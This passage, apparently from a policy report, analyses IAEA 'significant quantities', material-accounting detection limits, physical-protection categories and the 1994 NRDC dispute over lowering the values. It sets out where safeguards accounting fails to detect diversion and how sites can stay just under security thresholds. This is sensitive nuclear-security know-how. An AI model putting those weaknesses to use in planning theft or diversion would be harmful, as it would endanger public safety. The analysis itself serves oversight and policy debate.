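They objected that 75 kilograms looked disproportionately small as the limit for low-enriched uranium. A country could use 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium directly in an explosive, they argued, but could not use low-enriched uranium that way in any quantity. Yet the limit for low-enriched uranium was only three times the limit for highly enriched uranium, so either the low-enriched limit was too low or the highly enriched limit was too high.

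This complaint is fair for natural uranium but much weaker for uranium just below the 20 percent line, where most of the separative work is already complete. Cochran calculates that 75 kilograms of uranium-235 at about 20 percent enrichment would, if enriched further, yield roughly three significant quantities of highly enriched uranium. For that material the limit looks too high. A single figure for all uranium from depleted to 19.9 percent enriched was bound to be wrong for some of it, and the IAEA made this worse by using the 75-kilogram figure with a 20 percent dividing line instead of a 10 percent line, which would have narrowed the range.

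### The values in use today

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive device. These are the values in the 2022 edition of its glossary:

| Material | Class | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium with less than 80 percent plutonium-238 | Direct use | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | Direct use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
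| Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | Direct use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, including natural and depleted uranium | Indirect use | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | Indirect use | 20 tonnes of thorium |

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, reprints this table but mistakenly lists uranium-233 instead of uranium-235 in the last two uranium entries. He is right, however, in his main point that a significant quantity is a planning figure for inspectors, and not, as people often describe it, the amount or the minimum amount needed for one bomb. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium value would require about twice as many inspections, which helps explain why later calls to lower the values became so contentious.

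Direct-use material needs no further enrichment or time in a reactor before a state could make it into an explosive. The class includes plutonium in used fuel, although the fuel's radioactivity makes that plutonium much harder to get at. Everything else is indirect-use material. For enriched uranium, the dividing line is 20 percent, so 50 kilograms of uranium-235 count as two significant quantities at 20 percent enrichment but only two-thirds of one at 19.9 percent.

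The IAEA once inspected each type of plant to a standard set of criteria, but now writes a separate plan for each country. The IAEA (2022) says its current glossary reflects this greater emphasis on the "State as a whole". But inspectors still plan in significant quantities. When they analyse how a country might obtain material for a weapon, they look for the steps by which it could acquire one significant quantity.

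### Conversion and detection times

To decide what counted as timely, SAGSI started from conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. They leave out the time for transporting the material and for assembling the weapon. The table pairs the current estimates with the usual detection goals, which Cochran takes from the 2001 glossary:

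| Diverted material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel, chemical compounds or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

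The goals can be longer in countries where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material.

Cochran thinks 7 to 10 days is a reasonable estimate of the conversion time for metal, judging by how quickly Los Alamos worked in 1945. He is puzzled that the detection goal is a month. The IAEA's booklet suggests that the reason is practical, since a proper inventory usually means stopping the plant, and no operator could do that every week or so. SAGSI had therefore advised only that detection times should be of the same order of magnitude as conversion times.

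Inspectors could therefore meet their goal for separated plutonium and still detect a diversion only after the weapon parts were finished. Cochran wants much more warning. He argues that even a month is too short for the IAEA's staff to report to the Board and the Board to report to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomacy to work. He is right that diplomacy needs more time, but a longer detection goal would not provide it. Governments can gain time only if the material takes longer to convert, for example because it is still in used fuel.

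### Detecting a loss by accounting

At a reactor, inspectors can mostly rely on counting fuel assemblies, which are large and numbered. The IAEA's goal is to notice if a single one is missing. An assembly contains at most 400 grams of highly enriched uranium in a typical research reactor, and at most half a significant quantity of plutonium in an ordinary power reactor, so inspectors can detect losses smaller than a significant quantity.

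Plants that handle powders, liquids and gases are much harder to check. The operator adds up what should be there and compares it with a physical inventory. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

All of these terms come from imperfect measurements, so MUF is almost never exactly zero, even if nobody has taken anything. Suppose the combined error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. To keep false alarms to 5 percent, inspectors should raise the alarm only when MUF exceeds $1.645\sigma$. But if someone has removed exactly that amount, the measured figure will fall below the threshold half the time. For a 95 percent chance of an alarm, the true loss has to be another $1.645\sigma$ above the threshold. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect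 is therefore

$$L = 1.645\sigma + 1.645\sigma = 3.29\sigma$$

Consider a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and takes one inventory a year. In the early 1980s the IAEA put typical measurement uncertainty at about 1 percent. If that is the standard deviation, $\sigma$ is 80 kilograms, the alarm threshold is about 132 kilograms, and $L$ is about 263 kilograms. This is what the alarm would do for different losses:

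| Plutonium missing (kg) | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 percent |
| 8 | 1 | 6 percent |
| 80 | 10 | 26 percent |
| 132 | 16.5 | 50 percent |
| 263 | 33 | 95 percent |

Accounting at such a plant is barely better than no test at all for detecting a loss of one significant quantity. To detect a loss of 8 kilograms with 95 percent probability, the plant would have to cut its error from 1 percent to 0.03 percent. Monthly inventories would reduce the detectable loss to about 22 kilograms in any one month, but the plant would have to stop twelve times a year, and someone could still take a little each month.

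The example is close to a real case, the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated 246 kilograms for that plant, or more than 30 significant quantities, on the same assumptions of a 1 percent error and yearly inventories. Lyman (2005) cites the estimate in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

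Lyman suggests that the public would now accept more false alarms in return for better detection, as it does at airports. At a plant this size, this would improve detection only slightly, and far less than better measurements would. If inspectors accepted false alarms 20 percent of the time, the smallest loss they could reliably detect would fall from 263 kilograms to about 199, which is still 25 significant quantities.

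The same arithmetic supports the NRC staff's doubts about plants reprocessing 100 tonnes of used fuel a year. Such fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, so a plant would handle roughly a tonne of plutonium a year. With a 1 percent error, the smallest detectable loss would be 33 kilograms, about four times the goal.

The IAEA responded by separating the detection goal from the inspection goal. The detection goal remained one significant quantity at every plant, but the inspection goal for a particular plant could be looser if its instruments could not meet that standard. At a few plants making low-enriched fuel, the agency set inspection goals of up to five significant quantities. It argued that a state would still have to enrich diverted low-enriched uranium or irradiate it in a reactor, which would give inspectors another chance to detect the diversion. That argument does not apply to separated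 plutonium. In the early 1980s the agency could put off the question, because most of the large plants handling direct-use material were in the nuclear-weapon states and none was yet under its safeguards.

For large plutonium plants, the agency used a looser standard based on the $3.29\sigma$ formula. By 1991 it had dropped the term for this standard from its criteria, which did not make the measurements more accurate. Lyman notes that some people saw the change as a tightening of the rules, but he suspects it also hid how poorly accounting performed.

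The IAEA also chose to apply its goals plant by plant, although the American cable had called for a limit on losses across a whole country. A state could take less than one significant quantity from each of many plants. The agency considered this unlikely because so many people would have to cooperate, and said guarding against it would require inspections that governments would never accept.

Real discrepancies have taken years to settle. By 1994 a plutonium fuel plant at Tokaimura, separate from the JCO building, had about 69 kilograms unaccounted for. Much of it was powder stuck inside the sealed boxes where the work was done, and the instruments used to measure it had an uncertainty of about 15 percent. Lyman reports that the IAEA could not rule out that at least one significant quantity had been diverted. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the boxes, but the operator resisted until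 an American campaign group made the discrepancy public. After spending $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, the operator announced in November 1996 that the unaccounted-for amount was below 10 kilograms, which could still be more than a significant quantity.

### Containment and surveillance

Because accounting is weak at large plants, inspectors also rely on containment and surveillance. Containment means walls, containers and seals that make it hard to move material unnoticed. Surveillance means watching, mostly with cameras. If inspectors measure the plutonium in a store and then seal the door, they need not measure it again while the seal is intact. Their measurement may have been off by several kilograms, but they have good reason to think nothing has left since.

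These methods can also work faster than an inventory. In the 1977 cable, American officials wanted surveillance to reveal the removal of a significant quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a week, or within two to three months if the material was in used fuel. They also wanted assurance that nobody could move unreported material in or out of reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants without inspectors knowing. Otherwise a state might use a declared plant to process material that had never been in the accounts, and calculating MUF would not reveal it.

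But seals and cameras cannot show how much material is missing. If a camera fails or someone breaks a seal, inspectors have to go back to measuring, with the errors that involves. The cable therefore required measured inventories even where surveillance was in place.

The NRC staff supported the aim of monitoring everything that entered or left a plant, but doubted that the model agreement gave the IAEA enough authority to do it. They thought inspectors would have to keep a 24-hour watch, inside guarded perimeters, on every building that held nuclear material, and have the right to search every person and package going in or out.

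## Security categories for nuclear material, 1966 to 2011

IAEA safeguards inspectors check whether a government has diverted nuclear material from plants where it usually controls the guards, the gates and the records. Physical protection means guarding the material against theft and sabotage by an outside group, a dishonest employee, or both working together. Each government is responsible for its own guards, and the IAEA can only advise. Guards have failed if they take a month to discover a loss, although an inspector who discovers it in that time may have met the safeguards detection goal.

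### From American rules to an international table

The American rules grew out of the Atomic Energy Commission's work between 1966 and 1970. By 1973 they already exempted organisations with less than 5 kilograms, the quantity at which the top category now begins for highly enriched uranium. The later tables do not show how their quantities were derived.

The IAEA published its first recommendations as a booklet in June 1972. Matter (2010) dates the first version of INFCIRC/225, the information circular that replaced the booklet, to 1975. According to the IAEA's *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, a 1977 revision covered theft of material in use, storage and transport, in both peaceful and military programmes. The circular has no legal force of its own. However, the Australian foreign ministry, DFAT, explains that some supplier countries make it binding for the material they supply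 by writing it into their agreements with buyers.

Governments finished negotiating the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material in October 1979 and opened it for signature on 3 March 1980, according to the IAEA's *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1980). The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM)* dates its entry into force to February 1987. Its protection levels originally applied only to international transport. A member may not import material from a non-member without assurances that it will be protected at those levels in transit. Governments agreed an amendment in 2005 that extended the duties to material inside a country, but it took effect only in 2016. In the meantime, domestic security varied widely, with "no binding universal standards", according to *Strengthening Nuclear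 Security Against Post-September 11 Threats of Theft and Sabotage*.

According to the IAEA, the second revision of INFCIRC/225, in 1989, noted that a number of countries wanted the category table reviewed "as soon as possible". Revision 5, published in 2011, still had the same quantities. One likely reason is that the Convention contains the same table, so changing the quantities would have meant either amending a treaty or having two international documents with different numbers.

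### The three categories

These are the Revision 5 quantities. The NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* (1978, since updated) reprints them as part of the American export rules. The uranium rows give the weight of uranium-235 alone.

| Unirradiated material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
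| Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 10 percent or more but under 20 | – | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched above natural but under 10 percent | – | – | 10 kg or more |

Holders of smaller amounts, and of natural uranium, need only follow "prudent management practice". The categories have a step at 10 percent enrichment, as Hafstad's 1954 scheme did, but they omit his cap. No amount of uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, the upper part of the range known as high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), reaches Category I, the top category. Some specialists have since proposed Category I for large stocks of this material.

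Under the Convention, Category III material can be stored in any area with controlled access. Category II material needs constant surveillance, by guards or electronic devices, and a physical barrier with few entrances. For Category I material, only people vetted for trustworthiness may enter the storage area, and the guards must be in close contact with forces that can respond to an attack.

Before material in any of the three categories is transported, the sender, receiver and carrier must agree when, where and how they will transfer responsibility for it. Category I shipments also need escorts who watch the material constantly and can call for armed help.

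### The American formula for mixed holdings

The international table does not explain how to treat a site with some plutonium and some HEU. American law does. The eCFR's *Definitions*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, define a "formula quantity", the American equivalent of Category I, as 5,000 grams or more by this calculation:

$$\text{grams} = \text{U-235} + 2.5 \times (\text{U-233} + \text{plutonium})$$

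Uranium-235 counts only if the uranium is enriched to 20 percent or more. The factor of 2.5 is the ratio of the two Category I limits, 5 kilograms and 2 kilograms.

Suppose a laboratory has HEU containing 3,000 grams of uranium-235, and 900 grams of plutonium. Each is in Category II by itself. Together they come to

$$3{,}000 + 2.5 \times 900 = 5{,}250 \text{ grams}$$

so the laboratory needs Category I protection. If its uranium were enriched to 19.75 percent instead, the same 3,000 grams of uranium-235 would drop out of the sum. The total would be 2,250 grams, and the laboratory would be in Category II because of its plutonium.

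### Why Category I begins below a significant quantity

Category I begins at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU, a quarter and a fifth of the IAEA's significant quantities of 8 and 25 kilograms. The two sets of figures do not conflict, because neither is an estimate of how much material a bomb requires.

One reason for the lower figures is that thieves can strike more than once. If the strictest security began at 8 kilograms of plutonium, a store with 7 kilograms would have weaker security, and two thefts from such stores would yield well over a significant quantity. With the threshold at 2 kilograms, a group that robbed only the less protected stores would need at least five successful thefts to collect 8 kilograms, and the first theft would probably put every other store on alert.

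The adversary also differs between safeguards and security. The significant quantities are based on a state that has its own plants and is making its first explosive. Security planners must consider a group whose skills and aims they can only guess at, so they have more reason to be cautious. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, uses 4 kilograms of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8, and attributes the difference to the department's assumptions about the adversary.

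Purpose and cost matter at least as much. A lower significant quantity would require more inspections and set a detection goal even further below what accounting can detect at a large plant. Guards and radiation detectors at the door can stop a small package as it leaves, so they do not have this detection problem. Lowering a security limit costs money only at sites whose holdings lie between the old and new limits.

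These arguments explain why the security limits should be well below the significant quantities, but they would support limits of 1 and 3 kilograms about as well as 2 and 5.

### The discount for radioactive material

Used reactor fuel gets a lower category because its radiation makes it dangerous to handle. Under the international table, fuel classed as Category I or II before use may drop one category while its unshielded radiation exceeds 1 gray per hour at one metre. The table puts used fuel made from natural or low-enriched uranium in Category II, although a single power-reactor assembly may contain up to 4 kilograms of plutonium, twice the Category I threshold for separated plutonium.

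The Department of Energy once allowed a much larger reduction in category for highly radioactive material. *Graded Safeguards*, a Los Alamos paper by Wilkey and Crawford from about 1993, describes rules that put material above roughly the same dose rate in the lowest category, whatever the quantity.

People in the field called such material "self-protecting". This protection depends on thieves being unwilling to risk their health, and after the attacks of September 2001 few planners wanted to rely on that. The dose rate was also too low to stop anyone quickly. Half an hour at one metre would give a dose of about half a gray, roughly an eighth of what is often fatal without treatment. Even a fatal dose can take weeks or months to kill, as it did at Tokaimura.

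Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, reviewed the problem in the Belfer Center's *What Kind of Material Needs What Level of Security?* (2014). Studies of how long a theft would take suggested that the dose rate would have to be many tens of times higher than the figure in the IAEA's table to disable thieves before they finished. The Department of Energy came to allow the discount only where radiation gave "a high probability of failure of task(s) by an adversary". The IAEA kept its figure, but its recommendations now suggest that states "carefully consider" not using the discount if they expect adversaries willing to commit a malicious act.

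The lower security category for used fuel is also temporary, because the fuel becomes less radioactive every year. An old research reactor core can move back up to Category I, and a regulator will not notice unless it repeats the radiation measurement.

### The Department of Energy's attractiveness levels

The international table treats a kilogram of plutonium the same whether it is a metal ingot or spread through a tonne of scrap. The Department of Energy also considers how much work it would take to make the material usable in a weapon, and its *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023) sorts material into five attractiveness levels. The accompanying table gives the amounts of plutonium and of uranium-235 in HEU at which the two highest security categories begin.

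| Level | Examples | Category I from | Category II from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Assembled weapons | Any amount | – |
| B | Metal ingots and weapon components | 2 kg / 5 kg | 0.4 kg / 1 kg |
| C | Oxides, fuel elements, richer solutions | 6 kg / 20 kg | 2 kg / 6 kg |
| D | Dilute solutions, residues that need extensive processing | Never | 16 kg / 50 kg |
| E | Very dilute or highly irradiated material, all uranium below 20 percent | Never | Never |

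The US Department of Energy's Category I limits for pure metal match the international ones. The limits are three or four times higher for oxides and fuel, and there is no Category I for dilute material. The department also adds a Category IV below the other three, which includes any amount of uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. Ten kilograms of uranium-235 at 19.75 percent enrichment would therefore be in Category IV under the department's rules, but in Category II at a plant licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

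The case for these levels is that guards and vaults are scarce. *The Application of materials attractiveness in a graded approach to nuclear materials*, a paper from American weapons laboratories and the department, argues for combining quantity with attractiveness to find the minimum security needed to prevent an adversary from building an explosive. When Wilkey and Crawford wrote, weapons were coming back from the military faster than the department could build storage, and a rule based on mass alone would have filled its best vaults with contaminated scrap.

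A material's category depended heavily on the numerical limits between levels, which Wilkey and Crawford call "relatively arbitrary". Solids containing more than 10 percent nuclear material by weight were at level C, and most of those containing less were at level D. Moving from C to D multiplied the Category II limit by about eight. For example, 30 kilograms of uranium-235 was in Category I at level C but Category III at level D.

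The worst mismatch came in August 2002, when the United States helped fly 48 kilograms of 80 percent enriched uranium out of the Vinca institute in Serbia. The uranium contained about 38 kilograms of uranium-235, or one and a half significant quantities, and some 1,200 armed troops guarded the journey to the airport. It was in Category I under the international table, but Bunn points out that at a Department of Energy site it would have been in Category III, with "hardly any security". Going by the department's table, it could only have been in Category III if it counted as low-grade material.

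In 2014 the NRC's staff proposed reducing the security requirements for material containing less than 20 percent plutonium or HEU by weight. Bunn (2014) objected in *Comment on Proposed Rule on Enhanced Security at Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* that sites would no longer have to protect such material against the design basis threat, the official description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. They would instead rely on the police to chase the thieves and recover the material. Bunn found that in studies of ordinary police pursuits, officers caught the suspect 48 to 82 percent of the time.

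Bunn also disputed how much dilution helps. On a scale from 0 to 4, a National Academy of Sciences panel had rated the chemical barrier at 1 for pure plutonium oxide and 2 for mixtures that have to be dissolved and separated. The NRC had concluded in 1978 that blending plutonium into fuel should not lower its protection. NRC staff cited a classified Los Alamos study in support of their proposal, but did not outline its argument in the public documents. Bunn saw little benefit in the proposal, since the only two American fuel plants in Category I handled pure HEU. He did accept a smaller discount, such as requiring sites to defeat a somewhat weaker attack. In August 2026 the NRC's definition of a formula quantity still made no allowance for dilution.

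Attractiveness levels are better in principle, because losing an ingot is more serious than losing the same amount of plutonium in a tonne of scrap. However, the public evidence supports only a modest discount for less attractive material, and the department's step from level C to level D is very large. Mass tiers waste some guards on poor targets, but anyone with scales and an assay can apply them, and the results are much less open to dispute.

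### Staying under a limit

Any stepped rule rewards people for staying just below the step. A site with 4.9 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU avoids the cost of Category I protection, although its material is hardly less dangerous than 5 kilograms. A company with 8 kilograms can get the same saving by keeping 4 at each of two sites. Splitting the material has some security benefit, since a thief would get only half as much from either site, but the company still has 8 kilograms, and all of it is now under weaker protection.

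Attractiveness levels also create a temptation to reclassify material. Wilkey and Crawford recommend looking for material that could move to a lower level, because material in higher categories costs more to guard. They cite Sandia and Los Alamos studies of unused uranium fuel containing graphite. The department's decision tree had put both fuels at level C, and the studies moved them to D because of the bulk a thief would have to carry and the extra processing needed. The conclusions may well have been right, but the laboratories that benefited from cheaper storage belonged to the same organisation that made the judgement, and nobody had a similar incentive to look for material classified too low.

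Regulators have responded with rules that add material together. The NRC can declare neighbouring locations "contiguous sites" and count their holdings as one, but this does not cover a company whose two stores are in different cities. For transport, the eCFR's *Prohibitions* (1979) bars a licensee from splitting a formula quantity into small shipments that travel at the same time. A company sending three loads, each with 2 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU, can comply by waiting for one to arrive before the last one leaves. It can also give one load full protection, so that only 4 kilograms travel without it.

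The Department of Energy adds a third of the weight of a site's plutonium oxide to the weight of its plutonium metal, but only if the site has at least 200 grams of metal. A site with 190 grams of metal and 5.5 kilograms of oxide is in Category II. With ten more grams of metal, the two are added, the total becomes 2.03 kilograms, and the site moves to Category I. The department does not add plutonium to uranium, so the laboratory with 3,000 grams of uranium-235 and 900 grams of plutonium would be in Category II under its rules, even if all of the material were metal, and in Category I under the NRC's.

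The department's other safeguard is "roll-up", which covers the possibility that thieves could combine several small amounts into a large one. The Department of Energy's *DOE O 473.1* (2002) required a site to protect material at the higher level if small amounts within one security area added up to it, unless a study showed that a failure of the protection would not increase the risk. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), which replaced the 2023 order in August, still requires sites to consider roll-up, but a federal official responsible for the site now approves which stocks need the analysis, which scenarios it covers and how rigorous it must be. This lets a site ignore combinations that no thief could realistically assemble, but it also makes judgments about what is realistic more susceptible to pressure to save money on guards.

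## The dispute over the significant quantities since 1994

Security rules require the strictest protection for 2 kilograms of plutonium or more, while IAEA inspectors plan their work to detect a loss of 8 kilograms. There are reasons for the difference, but in August 1994 two analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, argued that the 8-kilogram figure was wrong. German police had been seizing plutonium apparently smuggled out of Russia, and newspapers were reporting that a bomb required anywhere from about 6 to 10 kilograms.

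Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, a revised version of the NRDC report, call the IAEA's values "technically indefensible". They wanted the agency to cut them about eightfold. This is how their proposal compares with the existing limits, in kilograms:

| Material | IAEA significant quantity | NRDC proposal | Category I begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
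| Plutonium | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Uranium-233 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 25 | 3 | 5 |

The proposed values are below even the Category I limits, so inspectors would have been trying to detect the loss of amounts that a site could hold without the strictest security.

Cochran told the New York Times that the figures came from personal calculations, government documents and conversations with weapon experts who would not be named. Outsiders cannot easily check these sources, but much of the argument does not depend on them. Cochran and Paine rejected the IAEA's view that only the established nuclear powers could build a weapon with less material. They wrote that American designers knew how by the early 1950s, that much of the knowledge had since become public, and that inspectors work in countries as advanced as Japan and Germany. They also objected to the allowance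 for manufacturing losses, because a state could recover much of the lost material. They thought a significant quantity should be well below the minimum needed for a weapon, because a state could take material from several plants.

They illustrated the effect of the significant quantity with a hypothetical fuel plant that handles 700 kilograms of plutonium a year. Each year about 15 kilograms stick inside the equipment, and instruments can measure this material to within about 10 percent. After five years 75 kilograms have built up, with an uncertainty of 7.5 kilograms, which is close to one significant quantity, so the IAEA becomes concerned. If the significant quantity were 1 kilogram, the uncertainty would exceed it in the first year, and the agency would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out about four years sooner. The example closely resembles the dispute over the plutonium fuel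 plant at Tokaimura.

### The IAEA's reply

The IAEA gave two answers and conceded more in the informal one, which came from its spokesman, David Kyd. In a Wall Street Journal article that Cochran and Paine reprint, he said the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," Kyd said. "They set the benchmarks."

Bruno Pellaud, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, replied formally on 13 September 1994. He agreed that the values came from analyses more than 25 years old, but wrote that the agency had reviewed them repeatedly. Each time it had considered the mass and isotopes of the material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had found too little reason to change the values. He did not claim that a weapon needs 8 kilograms. Pellaud was in effect describing a negotiated value, since cost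 is an odd factor to include when the official definition of a significant quantity refers only to whether someone could make an explosive.

Pellaud also argued that inspectors have some chance of detecting the loss of any amount, so a state that takes 7 kilograms could still be caught even though the significant quantity is 8. This argument is reasonable for a small store or a reactor, where inspectors count items, but weak for a large plant, where even the loss of 8 kilograms hardly raises the chance of an alarm above the false-alarm rate.

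Another IAEA defence, which Thomas Shea of the agency had set out in 1992, was that the values relate to a state without nuclear weapons acquiring its *first* explosive. On this reading, it does not matter that experienced weapon states need less. Cochran and Paine thought the values were too high even for a first device made with simple technology, and even after allowing for losses.

By this stage the two sides were often answering different questions. The minimum amount of material needed for a weapon is a question for weapon designers. The smallest loss inspectors can detect depends on instruments and statistics, and governments decide how much inspection to pay for. So someone can accept NRDC's answer about the weapon without accepting its proposal.

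### How little material is enough

The public evidence on this question mostly supports NRDC. Kyd accepted that countries with advanced weapons skills could build a weapon with less than 8 kilograms of plutonium. The US Department of Energy had recently begun to let its experts acknowledge that 4 kilograms could be enough. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government on nuclear weapons, said the significant quantity should fall to 4 kilograms, "and perhaps somewhat less", if it was meant to represent a hazardous amount. William Quirk, a weapon expert at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, cared less whether the right figure was 1, 2 or 4 kilograms, and favoured a reduction if economically feasible.

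The department now uses 4 kilograms as its own significant quantity. Moore attributes the difference to the department's assumptions about the adversary. That is plausible, but it does not make both figures equally good estimates for the same adversary. The IAEA's adversary is a government with its own engineers and plants, which ought to need less material than a group of thieves.

Carson Mark, the former Los Alamos theorist, disagreed with NRDC. He accepted that sophisticated designers could use less material but doubted that terrorists could, and thought announcing a lower standard would be a "self-deluding mistake". His argument applies better to guarding material against theft than to IAEA safeguards, which are aimed at states. Even for theft, regulators had long ago set limits well below 8 kilograms.

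Eight kilograms is too high if it is meant to be the least that a capable state would need. There is a strong case for 4 kilograms, because the department responsible for American nuclear weapons has acknowledged that figure. Lowering it to 1 kilogram depends much more on NRDC's own estimates, which the people best placed to confirm or refute are not free to discuss.

How much plutonium a bomb needs also mattered outside the inspection system. The CIA estimated in 1994 that North Korea had separated 8 to 9 kilograms of plutonium, which people generally took to be enough for one or two bombs. NRDC thought it could be enough for five or more.

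### How small a loss inspectors can detect

Lowering the significant quantity would require more accurate measurements without improving the instruments. To detect the loss of 8 kilograms reliably, a plant handling 8 tonnes of plutonium a year would need a measurement error of 0.03 percent, and its actual error is already far larger. To detect the loss of 1 kilogram, the error would have to be below 0.004 percent.

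Progress has been slow. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, found that the IAEA's expected error for a reprocessing plant was 1 percent in both 1990 and 2001. Designers spent some 15 years on the safeguards for the Rokkasho plant in Japan, but Shirley Johnson, who had led that work at the IAEA, acknowledged in 2006 that even with an error of 0.7 or 0.8 percent, the system would not come close to detecting the loss of one significant quantity.

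A weekly inventory could reveal the sudden loss of 8 kilograms, but one takes about a week at a large plant, so the plant would never run. The alternative is to measure the material while still in the pipes and tanks. One such system at Rokkasho had an uncertainty of 6 percent.

Kuperman and colleagues also collected cases from Europe, where Euratom inspectors apply the same detection times as the IAEA. At the THORP reprocessing plant in north-west England, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities. The liquid collected inside the plant for eight months before the operator's accountants noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, and it took another month to find the leak. In 2001 the operator and Euratom had told an IAEA symposium that the plant's system for tracking material in nearly real time was "fully operational". After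 the leak, the operator said its accounting system had not been designed to do that.

When a plutonium fuel plant at Cadarache in France closed in 2004, its operator expected to find about 8 kilograms of plutonium stuck in the equipment. By October 2009 workers had recovered 22 kilograms, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39.

There is no evidence that anyone stole plutonium from either plant. Arguing against the NRDC proposal in 1994, Marilyn Meigs, of the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, said that no diversion had ever taken place from a safeguarded site. But these cases make that claim hard to rely on, because if accountants can overlook 190 kilograms for eight months, one can conclude only that inspectors have never found a diversion.

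The cases give little support to NRDC's proposal either. The discrepancies at THORP and Cadarache were several times the existing significant quantity, so the response should already have been quicker under the existing value. Cutting it to 1 kilogram would mainly have made the same discrepancies count as more significant quantities. A lower value would have more practical effect at smaller plants, like the one in Cochran and Paine's example, where the error is between 1 and 8 kilograms, and at sites with little material. A laboratory with 6 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium now has about a quarter of a significant quantity, but would have two under the NRDC proposal. Cochran and Paine wanted inspectors to visit such places more often, in case a state combined several small stocks.

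Kuperman and colleagues drew a different lesson from the poor detection record, arguing that governments should not allow new plants of these types, or the expansion of old ones, until safeguards can meet their existing goals. This is far more ambitious politically than changing the significant quantities in a glossary, but for large plutonium plants it seems more logical, because it addresses inspectors' inability to meet those goals.

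Outsiders now have less information to judge any of this. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, noted that the IAEA's annual safeguards report stopped giving the agency's performance in verifying direct-use material as of 2010 (FDD 2017). Inspectors still have minimum goals for quantity and timing at each plant, but the report no longer shows how often they meet them.

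### What governments will pay for

In 1994 the IAEA had about 200 inspectors for some 1,000 nuclear sites in 60 countries, and spent $68 million a year inspecting them. Kyd said the cost could easily double if the agency had to account for smaller losses, and that the 121 member states preferred the higher values partly for this reason.

Moore estimated that halving the plutonium value would double the number of inspections. This assumes that inspectors must visit often enough to prevent a state from diverting a significant quantity between visits. If inspections kept rising in the same proportion, the NRDC value of 1 kilogram would require eight times as many inspections, or roughly 1,600 inspectors based on 1994 levels. Kyd, who was responding to NRDC's proposal, spoke only of doubling.

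Neither Kyd nor Moore estimates the cost in detail, and it probably varies a great deal between sites. Moore's rule makes most sense for a plant where someone could remove a little material every day. At a reactor, where inspectors already aim to notice a single missing fuel assembly, lowering the significant quantity might change much less. The effect could also be larger than the rule implies. Cochran raised the possibility in 2005 that a smaller amount of material could take less time to turn into weapon parts, which would be a reason to shorten the detection times as well.

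Meigs said that companies would also need new instruments in factories, trucks, planes and trains, which would be "so expensive that nobody would do it". She thought the real purpose of the proposal was to shut down reprocessing. Cochran did say openly that the world would be better off without weapon-usable material in commerce. But NRDC's motives do not affect how much plutonium a weapon needs, and the industry had an equally obvious interest in keeping the old value.

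According to Cochran, the IAEA inspected less often than its own targets required because it lacked resources and member countries resisted. Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded, which makes any change to the significant quantities politically charged among its members. Lowering them without more money would mostly have led the agency to miss more targets.

There was also a reasonable argument for spending any new money on detecting undeclared activities. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly near sites they had been visiting. Countries that wanted weapons had generally made their material in places outside inspection, which a stricter limit at declared plants would not have affected. Pellaud told NRDC that the agency was studying changes to the values together with new measures against undeclared activities, and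 would put a proposal to its Board of Governors in March 1995.

The IAEA went ahead with the measures but did not change the values. In 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for hidden activities. If the agency concludes that a country has none, it may inspect the declared plants less. By 2010 it was applying this approach in 47 states. Kuperman and colleagues object that the approach assumes inspectors can find every secret plant in a country, and that nobody will send diverted material abroad for processing. The reform therefore reduced inspection at many declared plants, although NRDC had asked for more.

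### The use of an agreed number

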